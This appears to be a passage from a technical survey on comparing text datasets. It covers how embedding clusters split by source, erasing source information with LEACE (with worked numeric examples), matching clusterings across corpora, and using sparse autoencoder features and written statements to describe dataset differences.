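The choice of dataset also matters beyond neurons and language models. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues explained the same image model with different probe datasets and got different explanations (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, 2023). Methods that rely on labelled concepts can report only those concepts, so an explanation of the class "bedroom" can mention beds if the dataset labels furniture, but not if it labels only animals and vehicles.

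The SAE features a researcher selects can also depend on the data used to select them, even when the SAE stays fixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks, using Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary probe used the model's vectors directly, while an SAE probe used only the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes in the training examples. One might expect named concepts to carry over to new texts better than raw vectors do.

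For eight tasks, the researchers tested the probes on texts that differed from the training data in a known way. Three tests changed the language, three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tasks. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes on these texts.

To find out why, Kantamneni and colleagues examined three tasks on which the SAE probes had done badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the eight features that best separated the classes, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. One task was to identify sentences containing the phrase "living room". The highest-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms. The lowest-ranked feature responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments, and presumably made the top eight because of a chance pattern in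 the training sentences.

Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the living-room probe's chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one by 2.4 percentage points on the shifted texts. On a task about logical entailment, the gain was 5.2 points. The probe for recognising politicians among historical figures, however, seemed to need all eight features. Irrelevant features therefore explain part of the failure. A relevant feature can also fail if it responds only to the form a concept took in the original texts, such as an English phrase.

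In another dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, a single SAE feature separated texts written by people from texts written by AI, largely by their punctuation. A researcher who named the feature after the task might call it "AI-written text", and the name would seem to fit more texts from the same dataset. But if the punctuation differed because of how someone had collected or cleaned the two groups, the feature would not help identify AI texts from other sources. A researcher can notice this problem from the feature's description, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods without an SAE identified misleading patterns of this kind about as well.

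## Clustering several datasets together

To look for shared themes, a researcher can pool the texts from all the datasets, compute an embedding for each document, and cluster the embeddings together. If complaints about price from hotel reviews and headphone reviews end up in the same cluster, they may be a shared theme. This is more direct than clustering each dataset separately and then matching up the clusters.

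Often, however, the clusters just separate the datasets. In *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024) pooled pairs of English and Chinese thesis abstracts, so both languages covered the same subjects. BERTopic still produced one topic with the English words "cell", "protein" and "gene" and another with their Chinese equivalents. It also produced separate English and Chinese topics about investment and the stock market.

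In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how embedding models are trained. A model often compares texts within a batch from a single source, so it learns to tell those texts apart but gets little training in placing texts from different sources close together. Multilingual models also train on large amounts of text in one language at a time, which tends to push the languages apart. The four corpora that Bolukbasi and colleagues ran through BERT also occupied largely separate regions.

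### Why K-means picks the source

Suppose a pool contains four documents, each embedded as two numbers. The first number depends on the source (3 for hotel reviews, −3 for headphone reviews), and the second depends on the theme (1 for complaints about price, −1 for praise of helpful staff). The documents lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1).

If K-means makes two clusters by source, their centres are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Every document is 1 away from its centre, so the total squared distance is 4. If it makes two clusters by theme, the centres are (0, 1) and (0, −1), every document is 3 away, and the total is 4 × 9 = 36. K-means aims for the smallest total, so it prefers the sources. Removing the first number reverses the preference:

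| Split | Total squared distance | Total without the first number |
|---|---|---|
| By source | 4 | 4 |
| By theme | 36 | 0 |

Increasing the number of clusters does not solve the problem. With K = 4, each document gets its own cluster. In a larger pool, price complaints about hotels and price complaints about headphones would form separate clusters, each with a clear theme, but the clustering would not show that the two share a theme. Chang and colleagues' topics follow this pattern.

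### Content, source and everything else

Fan and colleagues describe an embedding X as a sum of four parts:

X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + noise

Z is the content the researcher wants to compare, such as the topic. C contains the observed confounders, which are recorded attributes that also affect the embedding, such as source or language. U contains the unobserved confounders, which are unrecorded attributes that also affect it. Each matrix B holds the directions in which its attributes move the embedding. In the example, theme moves a document along (0, 1) and source moves it along (3, 0).

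The dot product of two embeddings is a common measure of their similarity. Two hotel reviews on different themes, with embeddings (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8. A hotel review and a headphone review that both complain about price, with embeddings (3, 1) and (−3, 1), have a dot product of −9 + 1 = −8. Dropping the first number from each embedding changes the dot products to −1 and 1, so the two price complaints become the more similar pair.

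### Erasing the source

In real embeddings, source rarely has a number of its own that a researcher can delete. Fan and colleagues therefore use LEACE, a method for concept erasure from Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*. It looks for the matrix P that changes the embeddings as little as possible while removing their covariance with the source labels:

minimise the average of ‖PX − X‖², subject to Cov(PX, C) = 0

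Belrose and colleagues prove that this constraint holds exactly when all sources have the same average embedding, and that no linear classifier can then predict the source better than a constant guess. The problem has a closed-form solution, so it needs no training by trial and error:

P = I − W⁺(WΣ)(WΣ)⁺W

Here I is the identity matrix, Σ is the covariance between the embeddings and the source labels, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, which extends the ordinary inverse to matrices that do not have one. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions. The calculation for one document has three steps:

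1. Subtract the average embedding of the pool and multiply by W.
2. Keep only the part that lies along the directions in which the source averages differ.
3. Undo the whitening and subtract the result from the original embedding.

In the example, the average is (0, 0) and whitening divides the first number by 3, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). The source averages differ only in the first number, so the second step keeps (1, 0). Undoing the whitening gives (3, 0), and subtracting this from (3, 1) leaves (0, 1).

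For a pool with C sources, LEACE removes at most C − 1 directions. With three sources, a 384-dimensional embedding loses at most two dimensions.

### Tests with known topics

Fan and colleagues tested whether erasure improves clusters of texts from several sources. They used newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills, and executive orders from the Comparative Agendas Project, which sorts political texts from different sources into the same 21 topic categories, such as education. They embedded the texts with ten models, ran K-means with K = 21 before and after erasing source information from the embeddings, and compared the clusters with the categories.

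Purity is the share of documents that belong to the most common category in their cluster. In the four-document example, clustering by theme has a purity of 1. Clustering by source has a purity of 0.5, although it does not separate the themes at all. Purity also tends to rise with the number of clusters and reaches 1 when every document has its own cluster.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance by counting pairs of documents:

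ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that share both a cluster and a category. If A of the N pairs share a cluster and B share a category, the value of S expected by chance is E = A × B / N. M is the average of A and B. The four documents form six pairs, and A and B are both 2, so E is about 0.67 and M is 2. Clustering by theme gives S = 2 and an ARI of 1, while clustering by source gives S = 0 and an ARI of −0.5. A random clustering scores about 0 on average.

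The table shows four of the ten models on all three sources together.

| Embedding model | Purity before | Purity after | ARI before | ARI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.269 | 0.411 | 0.096 | 0.205 |
| GIST-small | 0.330 | 0.483 | 0.131 | 0.259 |
| MPNet | 0.334 | 0.481 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| E5-large | 0.211 | 0.297 | 0.055 | 0.124 |

Both measures rose for all ten models, on the three sources together and on every pair of sources. Some gains were tiny. For E5-small on orders and newspapers, purity rose from 0.289 to 0.290. Even in the best result on the three sources, more than half of the documents did not belong to their cluster's main category, so source was not the only obstacle to finding the topics.

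### Finding the same event in another source

Fan and colleagues also tested whether they could use a document to retrieve its counterpart, a text about the same event from another source or in another language. Recall@1 is the share of documents whose nearest neighbour in the pool is their counterpart, and Recall@10 is the share whose ten nearest neighbours include it.

The largest gain came from summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and Italian. Erasing the language raised Recall@1 from 0.18 to 0.83 with E5-large, a multilingual model, but only from 0.003 to 0.023 with MiniLM, which is not multilingual. Erasure can remove a difference between languages, but it can't make up for an embedding that doesn't capture the meaning of German text. Erasing the source also helped E5-small match summaries of US Supreme Court cases from LexisNexis, a legal database, with those from Wikipedia,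 raising Recall@1 from 0.18 to 0.35.

The Swiss data suit erasure especially well because they consist of parallel summaries of the same court decisions in each language. To imitate incomplete data, Fan and colleagues randomly dropped one version of many cases, leaving nearly half of the texts without a counterpart. Both languages should still cover a similar mix of subjects, so their averages should differ mostly because of language. Newspapers and executive orders may also differ in topic, in which case the difference between their averages partly reflects content.

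Erasure helped most when a single direction dominated the embeddings. Across the paired datasets, the percentage gain in Recall@1 correlated at 0.79 with the share of variation along the first principal component, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. For German and French court summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost perfectly.

One could therefore remove the first principal component, which requires no labels. On the LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries, this worked as well as LEACE for E5-small but didn't help MiniLM. MiniLM's Recall@1 stayed at 0.231, while LEACE raised it to 0.313. Removing the component also made the embeddings worse for other tasks. Fan and colleagues removed a component learned from one corpus from the embeddings of unrelated legal texts, and in the worst case, MiniLM's score on a search task about consumer contracts fell from 0.656 to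 0.018. With LEACE, no score on five such tasks fell by more than 0.01.

Results from other methods also suggest that source or language information interferes. Chang and colleagues applied a matrix decomposition, then removed the dimension that differed most between English and Chinese. On the thesis abstracts, a measure of how well a topic's English and Chinese words belong together rose from −0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from −1 to 1. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to switch off features associated with a language. This improved searches in mixed-language collections, where documents in the query's language had crowded out relevant ones in other languages.

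### When nobody recorded the source

LEACE needs a source label for every document, but compilers of large datasets often lose this information. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) uses K-means clusters instead. If K-means tends to fail by grouping documents by source, its clusters can serve as guesses at the missing labels, and LEACE can erase the differences between them. The researchers chose K by the silhouette method, fitted the eraser on one part of each corpus, and tested it on the rest.

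On Swiss court summaries in three languages, the guessed labels worked as well as the real ones. With either set, Recall@10 was 0.969, and a linear classifier's score for identifying the language fell to 0.577, where 0.5 is chance. On Supreme Court summaries from three sources, the guessed labels left more information about the source, with a classifier score of 0.699 compared with 0.615 for the real labels. Recall@10 was nearly as good, at 0.787 with the guessed labels and 0.800 with the real ones.

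The method can erase the themes a researcher is looking for, because K-means groups documents by whatever pattern dominates the distances. If the four documents were at (±1, ±3) instead of (±3, ±1), K-means would group them by theme, and LEACE would then erase the theme and keep the source. Someone has to read the clusters before deciding that they represent sources.

### When theme and source go together

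The decomposition assumes that content and source are uncorrelated. Suppose the pool contains only the documents at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), so all hotel reviews complain about price and all headphone reviews praise the staff. The source averages then differ along (3, 1), which combines source and theme. LEACE removes this whole direction, which moves both documents to (0, 0) and erases the theme along with the source.

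Deleting only the first number would have kept the theme, but nothing in these two documents shows that the first number stands for source and the second for theme. The same data could have come from a pool in which the meanings were reversed, so no method can separate source from theme without further information, such as hotel reviews that praise the staff.

A partial association causes two smaller problems. Suppose there are three documents each at (3, 1) and (−3, −1), and one each at (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The source averages are (3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5), and in this case LEACE subtracts from every document the average of its source. The second number then becomes:

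| Document | Number in the pool | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, price | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Headphones, price | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Hotel, staff | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Headphones, staff | 3 | −1 | −0.5 |

The gap between the two themes' averages has shrunk from 2 to 1.5, so some of the information about theme has been lost. The price complaints, which used to have the same value, now have different values depending on their source. K-means would still find the themes here, but it might not with a stronger association or more noise.

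He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is general. If a theme and a source are associated, and the embeddings after erasure still have different averages for examples with and without the theme, the embeddings must also retain linear information about the source within at least one of those two groups. Their experiments use images, but the proof applies to any embeddings. In one hospital's chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube and 11% of those without one showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE erased information about the chest tube from the embeddings, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

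Fan and colleagues found in their benchmarks that an eraser fitted on one corpus does little harm to other texts. This does not rule out the kind of damage described above, because the eraser may still have removed themes associated with source from the corpus the researcher is studying. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that LEACE may distort content in proportion to how strongly that content depends on the confounder.

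Some variants protect a known theme. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes a method that erases one attribute while preserving the embeddings' covariance with another, unless the two lie along the same direction. He et al. instead erase the source separately within each value of the theme. Both methods need theme labels, which researchers don't have when they are still looking for the themes.

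### What the eraser leaves behind

LEACE makes the averages of the sources equal, but the sources can still differ in other ways. Suppose that after erasure two documents from one source lie at −2 and 2 on a line, and two from another source both lie at 0. Both averages are 0, but K-means with K = 3 would still separate the sources, putting the two documents at 0 in one cluster and each of the others in its own cluster.

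Such patterns can carry a lot of information. In one test in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a non-linear classifier identified the unwanted attribute 88.0% of the time before LEACE and 84.5% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. Kiepura and colleagues also found that non-linear classifiers could often still identify the source in embeddings that had become much better for search. Finding similar documents therefore does not require removing every trace of the source, but the remaining trace may still affect a particular cluster.

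The eraser also removes information only about the labels it was given. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) reports that sentences in the languages used to fit LEACE mixed well afterwards, while sentences in other languages still partly grouped by language. Fan and colleagues' example of an unlabeled difference is an unreported change in how someone collected a corpus over many years. Labels can also be too detailed to help. Fan and colleagues' English news articles came from dozens of outlets, often with only a few articles each, and erasing the outlet did not improve the search for matching articles.

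### Measuring whether a cluster is mixed

A cluster's source shares mean little without those of the whole pool. If a pool contains 9,000 hotel reviews and 1,000 headphone reviews, a cluster with 70 hotel reviews and 30 headphone reviews may look like a hotel cluster. But only 10% of the pool is about headphones, so headphone reviews are three times as common in this cluster as one would expect:

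relative share = (source's share of the cluster) / (source's share of the pool)

A value of 1 means the source is as common in the cluster as in the pool. The size of the cluster matters too. A random group of 100 reviews from this pool would contain about 10 headphone reviews, give or take 3, so 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. Three headphone reviews in a group of ten would give the same relative share, but at least that many would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

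A researcher can measure how closely a whole clustering matches the source datasets by computing purity or the ARI with source labels in place of topics. A high value means that the clusters reproduce the sources. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) did this for three corpora of literary texts and rewritings by language models. With three clusters, purity was 0.67 for embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Separation by source was of interest there because the study was about style, but it would be a warning sign in a search for shared themes.

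Sudhoff, Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *Paid Voices vs. Public Feeds*, pooled about 17,000 climate advertisements from Meta and 19,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They called a theme dominant on one platform if more than 70% of its texts came from there. Of 354 themes, 145 were dominant on Meta, 112 were dominant on Bluesky, and the other 97 were shared.

The threshold is reasonable here because the platforms contribute similar shares of the texts, 47% and 53%. By contrast, in the pool of hotel and headphone reviews, a random cluster would usually count as dominated by hotels. Chance is unlikely to explain many of the 257 themes dominated by one platform unless their clusters are small, since a random group of 100 texts would very rarely exceed the threshold. But the count doesn't show whether the platforms discuss different things or the same things in a different style. Repeating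 the clustering after erasing platform information would show which of the 257 themes become mixed.

### Balanced artefacts and unbalanced themes

A cluster can contain equal numbers of texts from each source and still be a dataset artefact. Suppose that someone copied whole web pages, so half of the texts from each source include the same cookie notice. The notice adds a third number to the embedding, 5 with the notice and −5 without it, so there are now eight documents, at (±3, ±1, ±5). After the researcher erases the source, splitting the documents by theme leaves a total squared distance of 200, while splitting them by cookie notice leaves 8. K-means therefore returns one cluster with the notice and one without it, each with equal numbers from each source.

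The notice is equally common in both sources, so it has no covariance with the source labels and LEACE cannot remove it. In Fan and colleagues' terms, it is an unobserved confounder. A language model might label the cluster "online privacy", and the cluster's even mix of sources would seem to confirm a shared theme. Deleting the notice from the texts and clustering them again would show whether the cluster depends on it.

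Erasure can also produce a balanced cluster from documents that share no theme. In the pool with only (3, 1) and (−3, −1), both documents end up at (0, 0), so any algorithm would put them together. The cluster is half hotels and half headphones, but one review complains about price and the other praises the staff. A reader could find the mistake by checking the original texts, but not from the source shares.

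An unbalanced cluster can also reflect a real difference between datasets. Hotel guests write about breakfast and headphone buyers do not, so a cluster about breakfast should come almost entirely from hotel reviews. In Sudhoff and colleagues' pool, the theme "Corporate climate sabotage" was dominant on Bluesky, with 5,599 posts. Advertisers selling solar panels have little reason to pay for attacks on corporations, so a difference in content is plausible.

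When a cluster comes mostly from one source, a researcher can check why by having people or a language model look through the other source for texts that fit the cluster's label, rather than relying on the same embeddings. If they find many advertisements in other clusters that accuse companies of sabotaging climate policy, the platforms share the theme and the embeddings have separated it by source. If a thorough search finds almost none, the imbalance reflects what the two collections contain, although it may still result from how the texts were chosen.

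## Comparing the themes of real corpora

Researchers can look for shared themes by clustering each dataset separately, rather than clustering all the vectors together, and then comparing the words in the clusters. If hotel reviews and headphone reviews each produce a cluster with "overpriced", "expensive" and "refund", the two clusters match, even if their vectors lie far apart.

### Matching separate clusterings

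Such a comparison needs a rule for when two clusters match. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, used one to compare BERT and two related models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They ran the same texts through both versions of a model, made 600 clusters per layer with Ward's method, and matched cluster A with cluster B if

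(number of A's words that are also in B) / (number of words in A) ≥ 0.95

The researchers counted only clusters with more than five different words. After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews, 52% of BERT's clusters in the embedding layer had a match in the other version. The share fell in higher layers and was close to zero at the top, where many clusters now consisted almost entirely of words from reviews with the same sentiment. When the researchers instead fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech, about 84% of its clusters in the final layers matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% before fine-tuning. Clusters therefore depend on the model's training as well as on the texts, so a comparison of two corpora should use the same version of a model for both.

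The threshold also affects how much overlap a study finds. Suppose five clusters from hotel reviews have 20 words each, and their closest counterparts in headphone reviews contain 20, 18, 16, 15 and 8 of those words. With a threshold of 0.95, one cluster matches, so the overlap is 20%. With 0.8 it is 60%, and with 0.7 it is 80%. Durrani and colleagues found the same patterns with lower and higher thresholds, which supports the decline towards the higher layers, but the 52% still depends on the threshold.

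The rule's result can also depend on which corpus's clusters are tested against the other's. Hotel reviews might have three small clusters about room rates, deposits and refunds, while headphone reviews have one large cluster about money. All three small clusters could fit inside the large one, which would not fit inside any of them. Very large clusters can also match by chance. If one cluster contained half of the vocabulary, a random six-word cluster would match it 11% of the time at a threshold of 0.8, because only five of the six words need to be in the large cluster.

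In *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) avoid such accidents by matching only clusters whose sizes differ by at most 40%, but this also rules out any match between the large cluster about money and the three small ones. They studied how multilingual models group words in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic. Because the words differ between languages, they count a word as matched if the other cluster contains any of its ten most likely translations. A cluster is aligned if at least 80% of its words are matched. Their first measure, CALIGN, is the share of clusters in one language that are aligned with a cluster in another.

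CALIGN was highest in the upper layers, reaching 42% for German and English in a multilingual BERT fine-tuned to recognise names. In the lower layers, many clusters were of words with the same ending, such as "-ly" in English or "-lich" in German. In layer 12 of one model, both languages had a cluster of colours, which is a better example of a shared theme than a word ending.

The other measure, COLAP, clusters words from several languages together. It counts a cluster as overlapping if at least two languages each supply 30% or more of its words. In the decoder of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, up to about 80% of clusters overlapped for French and English, but only about 25% for Arabic and English. CALIGN was below 3% for German and English in the same decoder. The difference between the measures may come partly from the language pairs, but the measures also count different things.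 One overlapping cluster contained German and English words with the letters "olog", so languages can share a cluster because of spelling. This is much less likely for Arabic and English, which use different scripts.

A high COLAP score is also easy to reach by chance, so it does not show that the clusters have shared themes. If half the words in a pool are French and half are English, a random group of 20 words will contain at least six from each language 96% of the time. A low score does show that the model separates the languages.

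Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may seem arbitrary, though the overall patterns were the same with other values. One way to interpret a score is to measure how many matches occur by chance. A researcher could shuffle the translation dictionary, giving each word another word's translations, and reapply the same rule. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used shuffled controls in a related comparison of models each trained on only one language. Alignment was higher than in the controls for every pair of models, so some of it seems to come from the languages themselves and the world they describe.

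Poor alignment can also be due to the model. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) found that in EuroLLM, a multilingual model, a language's alignment with the shared concepts depended on its share of the training data. A theme in a language with little training data might therefore have no match in another language, even if people write about it just as often in both.

A more basic problem with matching by words is that real corpora differ in content. Durrani and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same texts, and Mousi and colleagues used parallel texts, so the content was the same by design. Hotel guests and headphone buyers may make the same complaint in different words. If 5 of the 20 words in a hotel cluster, such as "room" and "night", do not occur in its counterpart, the clusters fail to match at a threshold of 0.8. The rule of Durrani and colleagues can also produce false matches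 because it compares words without their contexts, so "bank" in a travel guide would match "bank" in financial news.

### One dictionary for every dataset

Jiang and colleagues don't need to match clusters, because they describe every dataset with the same SAE features. Their method has four steps:

1. A reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text. An SAE from Goodfire computes how strongly each of its 65,536 features is active on every token.
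2. For each feature, the researchers keep only the highest activation on any token. This gives one vector per text.
3. They calculate the share of texts in each dataset that activate a feature, and subtract one share from the other.
4. A language model relabels the 200 features with the largest differences and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses. A language model then checks each hypothesis against every text.

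If a feature for complaints about price is active in 30% of hotel reviews and 12% of headphone reviews, the difference is 18 percentage points. The feature is also a candidate for a shared theme because it occurs in both datasets. To find what is distinctive about one of several datasets, the researchers take each feature's share in that dataset and subtract its highest share among the others.

Taking the maximum counts a passing mention as much as a whole text about a theme. It also gives longer texts more chances to activate a feature. If a feature activates at random on one token in 1,000, it will appear in about 10% of 100-token texts and 63% of 1,000-token texts. A dataset with longer texts could therefore seem to contain more of almost every theme, unless the researcher compares texts of similar length.

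Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on differences they already knew. They compared film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and chatbot answers with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 different tones. GPT-5 rated how well the five features with the largest differences matched the true genre or tone, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 for an unrelated one. The average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. For the "imaginative" tone, GPT-5 gave a 0 to a feature about groups of people gathering to share stories.

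As a baseline, the researchers gave both sets of texts to GPT-5 and asked for the main difference between them. Its answers scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. Asking a strong language model directly may work better when the difference is as obvious as a film's genre.

The SAE was more useful for comparing the answers of ten chatbot models. The alternative was to have a language model describe the differences between answers to the same prompt, then summarise or cluster its descriptions. The table shows how many million tokens each method used to produce its hypotheses.

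| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summaries | Language model, clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chatbot models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-Next and Vicuna-7B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The language-model methods used about two to eight times as many tokens as the SAE. The gap is largest for the ten models because the SAE processes each answer once, while the other methods process the answers again for every comparison. These figures do not include training the SAE, which already existed.

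The SAE's hypotheses also described larger differences on average. But in comparisons of only two sets of answers, they covered about as many of the distinctive answers as the other methods' hypotheses did, or slightly fewer.

Grok-4 ended its answers with an offer of further help 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next most frequent. GPT-OSS-120B used tables 38 points more often than any other model, and its answers contained garbled special characters 35 points more often. The tables are probably a habit of the model, but the garbled characters could have come from the way the answers were saved. Frequencies alone are not enough to tell a model's habit from a dataset artefact.

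### Features that occur together

Jiang and colleagues also look for pairs of features that tend to occur in the same texts. They measure this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(i, j) = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both features. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they occur only together. Suppose two features each occur in 10 of 1,000 texts and occur together in 8. By chance they would occur together in only 0.1 texts on average, so the ratio in the first logarithm is 80 and the NPMI is 0.91. If two features each occur in 500 of the texts and occur together in 400, the overlap is again 80% but the NPMI is only 0.51, so the measure gives rare combinations higher scores.

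Many high values are uninteresting, such as the one for "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings.

To test the method, researchers added ten texts with an unusual combination of features to 990 texts from the Pile. In one test, the added texts were in Croatian and full of emojis, and in another, they explained the rules of baseball in slang. The SAE method recovered these combinations, while a language model that read the texts sometimes missed them, depending on the order. In a larger test, 0.5% of 10,000 texts were planted, and the language model read the texts in ten batches of 1,000. It found the link between baseball and slang in four batches and the link between Croatian and emojis in two.

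Jiang and colleagues already knew what they were looking for, which made the SAE's task easier. They used keywords to identify relevant pairs and counted "Russian" as a match for Croatian. Someone who didn't know the answer would have to recognise the pattern in a list of feature pairs. About 61,500 of the SAE's features have labels, which makes roughly 1.9 billion possible pairs, so some will have high values by chance. To check for this, the researchers had a language model verify both features of a pair in a sample of texts. The verified values were generally higher for the SAE's pairs than for pairs proposed by a language model or a topic model.

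### Two patterns in training data

Jiang and colleagues found two patterns in 5,000 texts from the Pile. One was the link between software and the question-and-answer format of StackExchange. In the other, features for biography occurred with features for lists of categories. These texts were articles from Wikipedia, another of the Pile's main sources, that still included their category lists.

Mixing sources can create such a pattern even if there is no link within any of them. Suppose a corpus contains 100 texts from StackExchange, all in question-and-answer format and 90 of them about software. It also contains 900 other texts, none in that format and 50 about software. Across the whole corpus, the NPMI of the format and the topic is 0.77. Within StackExchange it is 0, because every text has the format. A researcher would need questions and answers from other sites to find out whether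 the link goes beyond the choice of sources.

The biography pattern is a clearer example of a dataset artefact. People's life stories are a real theme, but the pattern also depends on the category lists, which are there because someone kept them when collecting the articles. The pattern would disappear in a corpus that contained the same Wikipedia articles without the lists, even though the theme would still be present.

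Finding such patterns does not always require an SAE. When the researchers gave a language model texts from the Pile, it also linked technical discussions of software with the "question-and-answer format typical of programming forums". In a sample, 95% of the texts in this format were technical discussions of software, and 59% of the technical discussions were in this format. The 95% figure is not surprising, since the description of the format already mentions programming.

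Jiang and colleagues found the Tulu 3 phrase "I hope it is correct" in a sample of 10,000 prompts and answers. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) occurred in prompts whose answers activated features for "hope". The language-model baseline missed this pattern. The phrase also began as an artefact of a formatting instruction, given to the model that had generated the training answers.

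This time the researchers also tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the pattern. They identified five prompt features that might trigger the phrase "I hope it is correct" and had the model answer new prompts with different combinations of them. It tended to write the phrase when a mathematics problem had several parts and involved a character. Some programming problems with these two features also triggered the phrase, although the original pattern concerned mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the same base model but different further training, never used it.

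High co-occurrence in the training data pointed to both the StackExchange pattern and the Tulu phrase, but only the new prompts showed that a model had learned the phrase. Jiang and colleagues ran no such test for the Pile, so their results don't show whether a model trained on it associates question-and-answer text with software.

### Choosing the kind of similarity

Labelled features also let researchers choose which property of the texts to cluster by. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. With ordinary embeddings, the groups reflected the content of the problems, such as money, time or counting objects. When the researchers used only the 500 SAE features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the groups reflected the style of the solutions. One group contained solutions organised with words like "first" and "then", and another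 contained explanations with "so" and "since".

A language model assigned each solution to a group using only the group descriptions. It chose the original group for 55% to 75% of the solutions in the three style groups, so these groups are recognisable but not sharply separated.

The same filter could remove features for a website's layout or a privacy placeholder before a researcher looks for shared themes. This requires no source labels, unlike erasing source information from embeddings, but it works only if the feature labels are right and no remaining feature carries the same information.

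Girrbach and Akata used SAE features as themes to compare four image datasets and found that some focused more on objects and others on people.

### Blind spots of the dictionary

A fixed dictionary makes datasets comparable, but it can only reveal differences that its features capture. Goodfire trained the SAE on the chatbot conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In another test, Jiang and colleagues used the features to search for texts with particular properties, such as tone. The search worked better on chatbot answers, reasoning traces and the Pile than on biology abstracts and short stories. The SAE may therefore describe some corpora in more detail than others.

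About 4,000 of the 65,536 features have no available label. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because Goodfire removed many features for harmful content. If so, comparing two collections of abusive messages could miss the differences that matter most. An SAE trained from a different seed might also have different features, although comparing datasets with a single SAE avoids a mismatch between dictionaries.

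Jiang and colleagues also mention feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a more general one. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for complaints about price and another for complaints about resort fees, and only the second is active when a guest complains about a resort fee. A researcher who looked only at the general feature would undercount price complaints in hotel reviews, and might conclude that headphone buyers complain about price more often than hotel guests do.

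Features can also respond to different things in different sources, as neuron 221 in BERT did. The final check in Jiang and colleagues' method reduces this risk because a language model tests the written hypothesis on the texts instead of relying on the feature. However, the check covers only the hypotheses that the features suggested.

### Themes written as statements

A language model can also propose themes in words and check each text for them, so the themes need not come from a fixed dictionary. Each theme is a statement that is true or false of a text, such as "complains about the price". *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses such statements to define clusters, track changes over time and explain differences between groups of texts.

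Searching through all possible statements is impractical, so to form clusters, the algorithm first adjusts a set of vectors until each is similar to the embeddings of one group of texts. It then sorts a sample of texts by their similarity to each vector, and a language model proposes statements that fit the most similar texts but not the least similar ones. The algorithm checks which texts each statement fits and keeps the statement whose results best match the similarities. In later rounds, it replaces the least useful statement with a better one.

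For clustering, the best set of statements is the one that makes the texts most probable. A text in a cluster of n texts has a probability of 1/n, which adds log n to the loss. A text that fits no statement goes into a background cluster that contains every text. In a corpus of 1,000 texts, it adds log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the statement "complains about the price" is true of 100 texts, each of them adds only 4.6. If a vaguer statement is true of 500 texts, each adds 6.2. The loss is therefore lower when the statements are specific, as long as together they cover most of the corpus.

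Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 2,048 texts with 14 known topics from DBPedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The table gives the closest statements the algorithm found for some of these topics, with their F1 scores.

| Known topic | Closest theme found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete | Sports | 0.98 |
| School | Schools | 0.97 |
| Company | Business and industry | 0.83 |
| Plant | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.68 |
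| Animal | A specific species of plant or animal | 0.65 |
| Artist | Music | 0.37 |

In this collection, "sports" and "athlete" apply to almost the same texts, although they are different concepts. They would overlap less in a corpus with many articles about stadiums and tournaments. A statement that fits one dataset well can therefore be too broad for another, as can an SAE feature's label.

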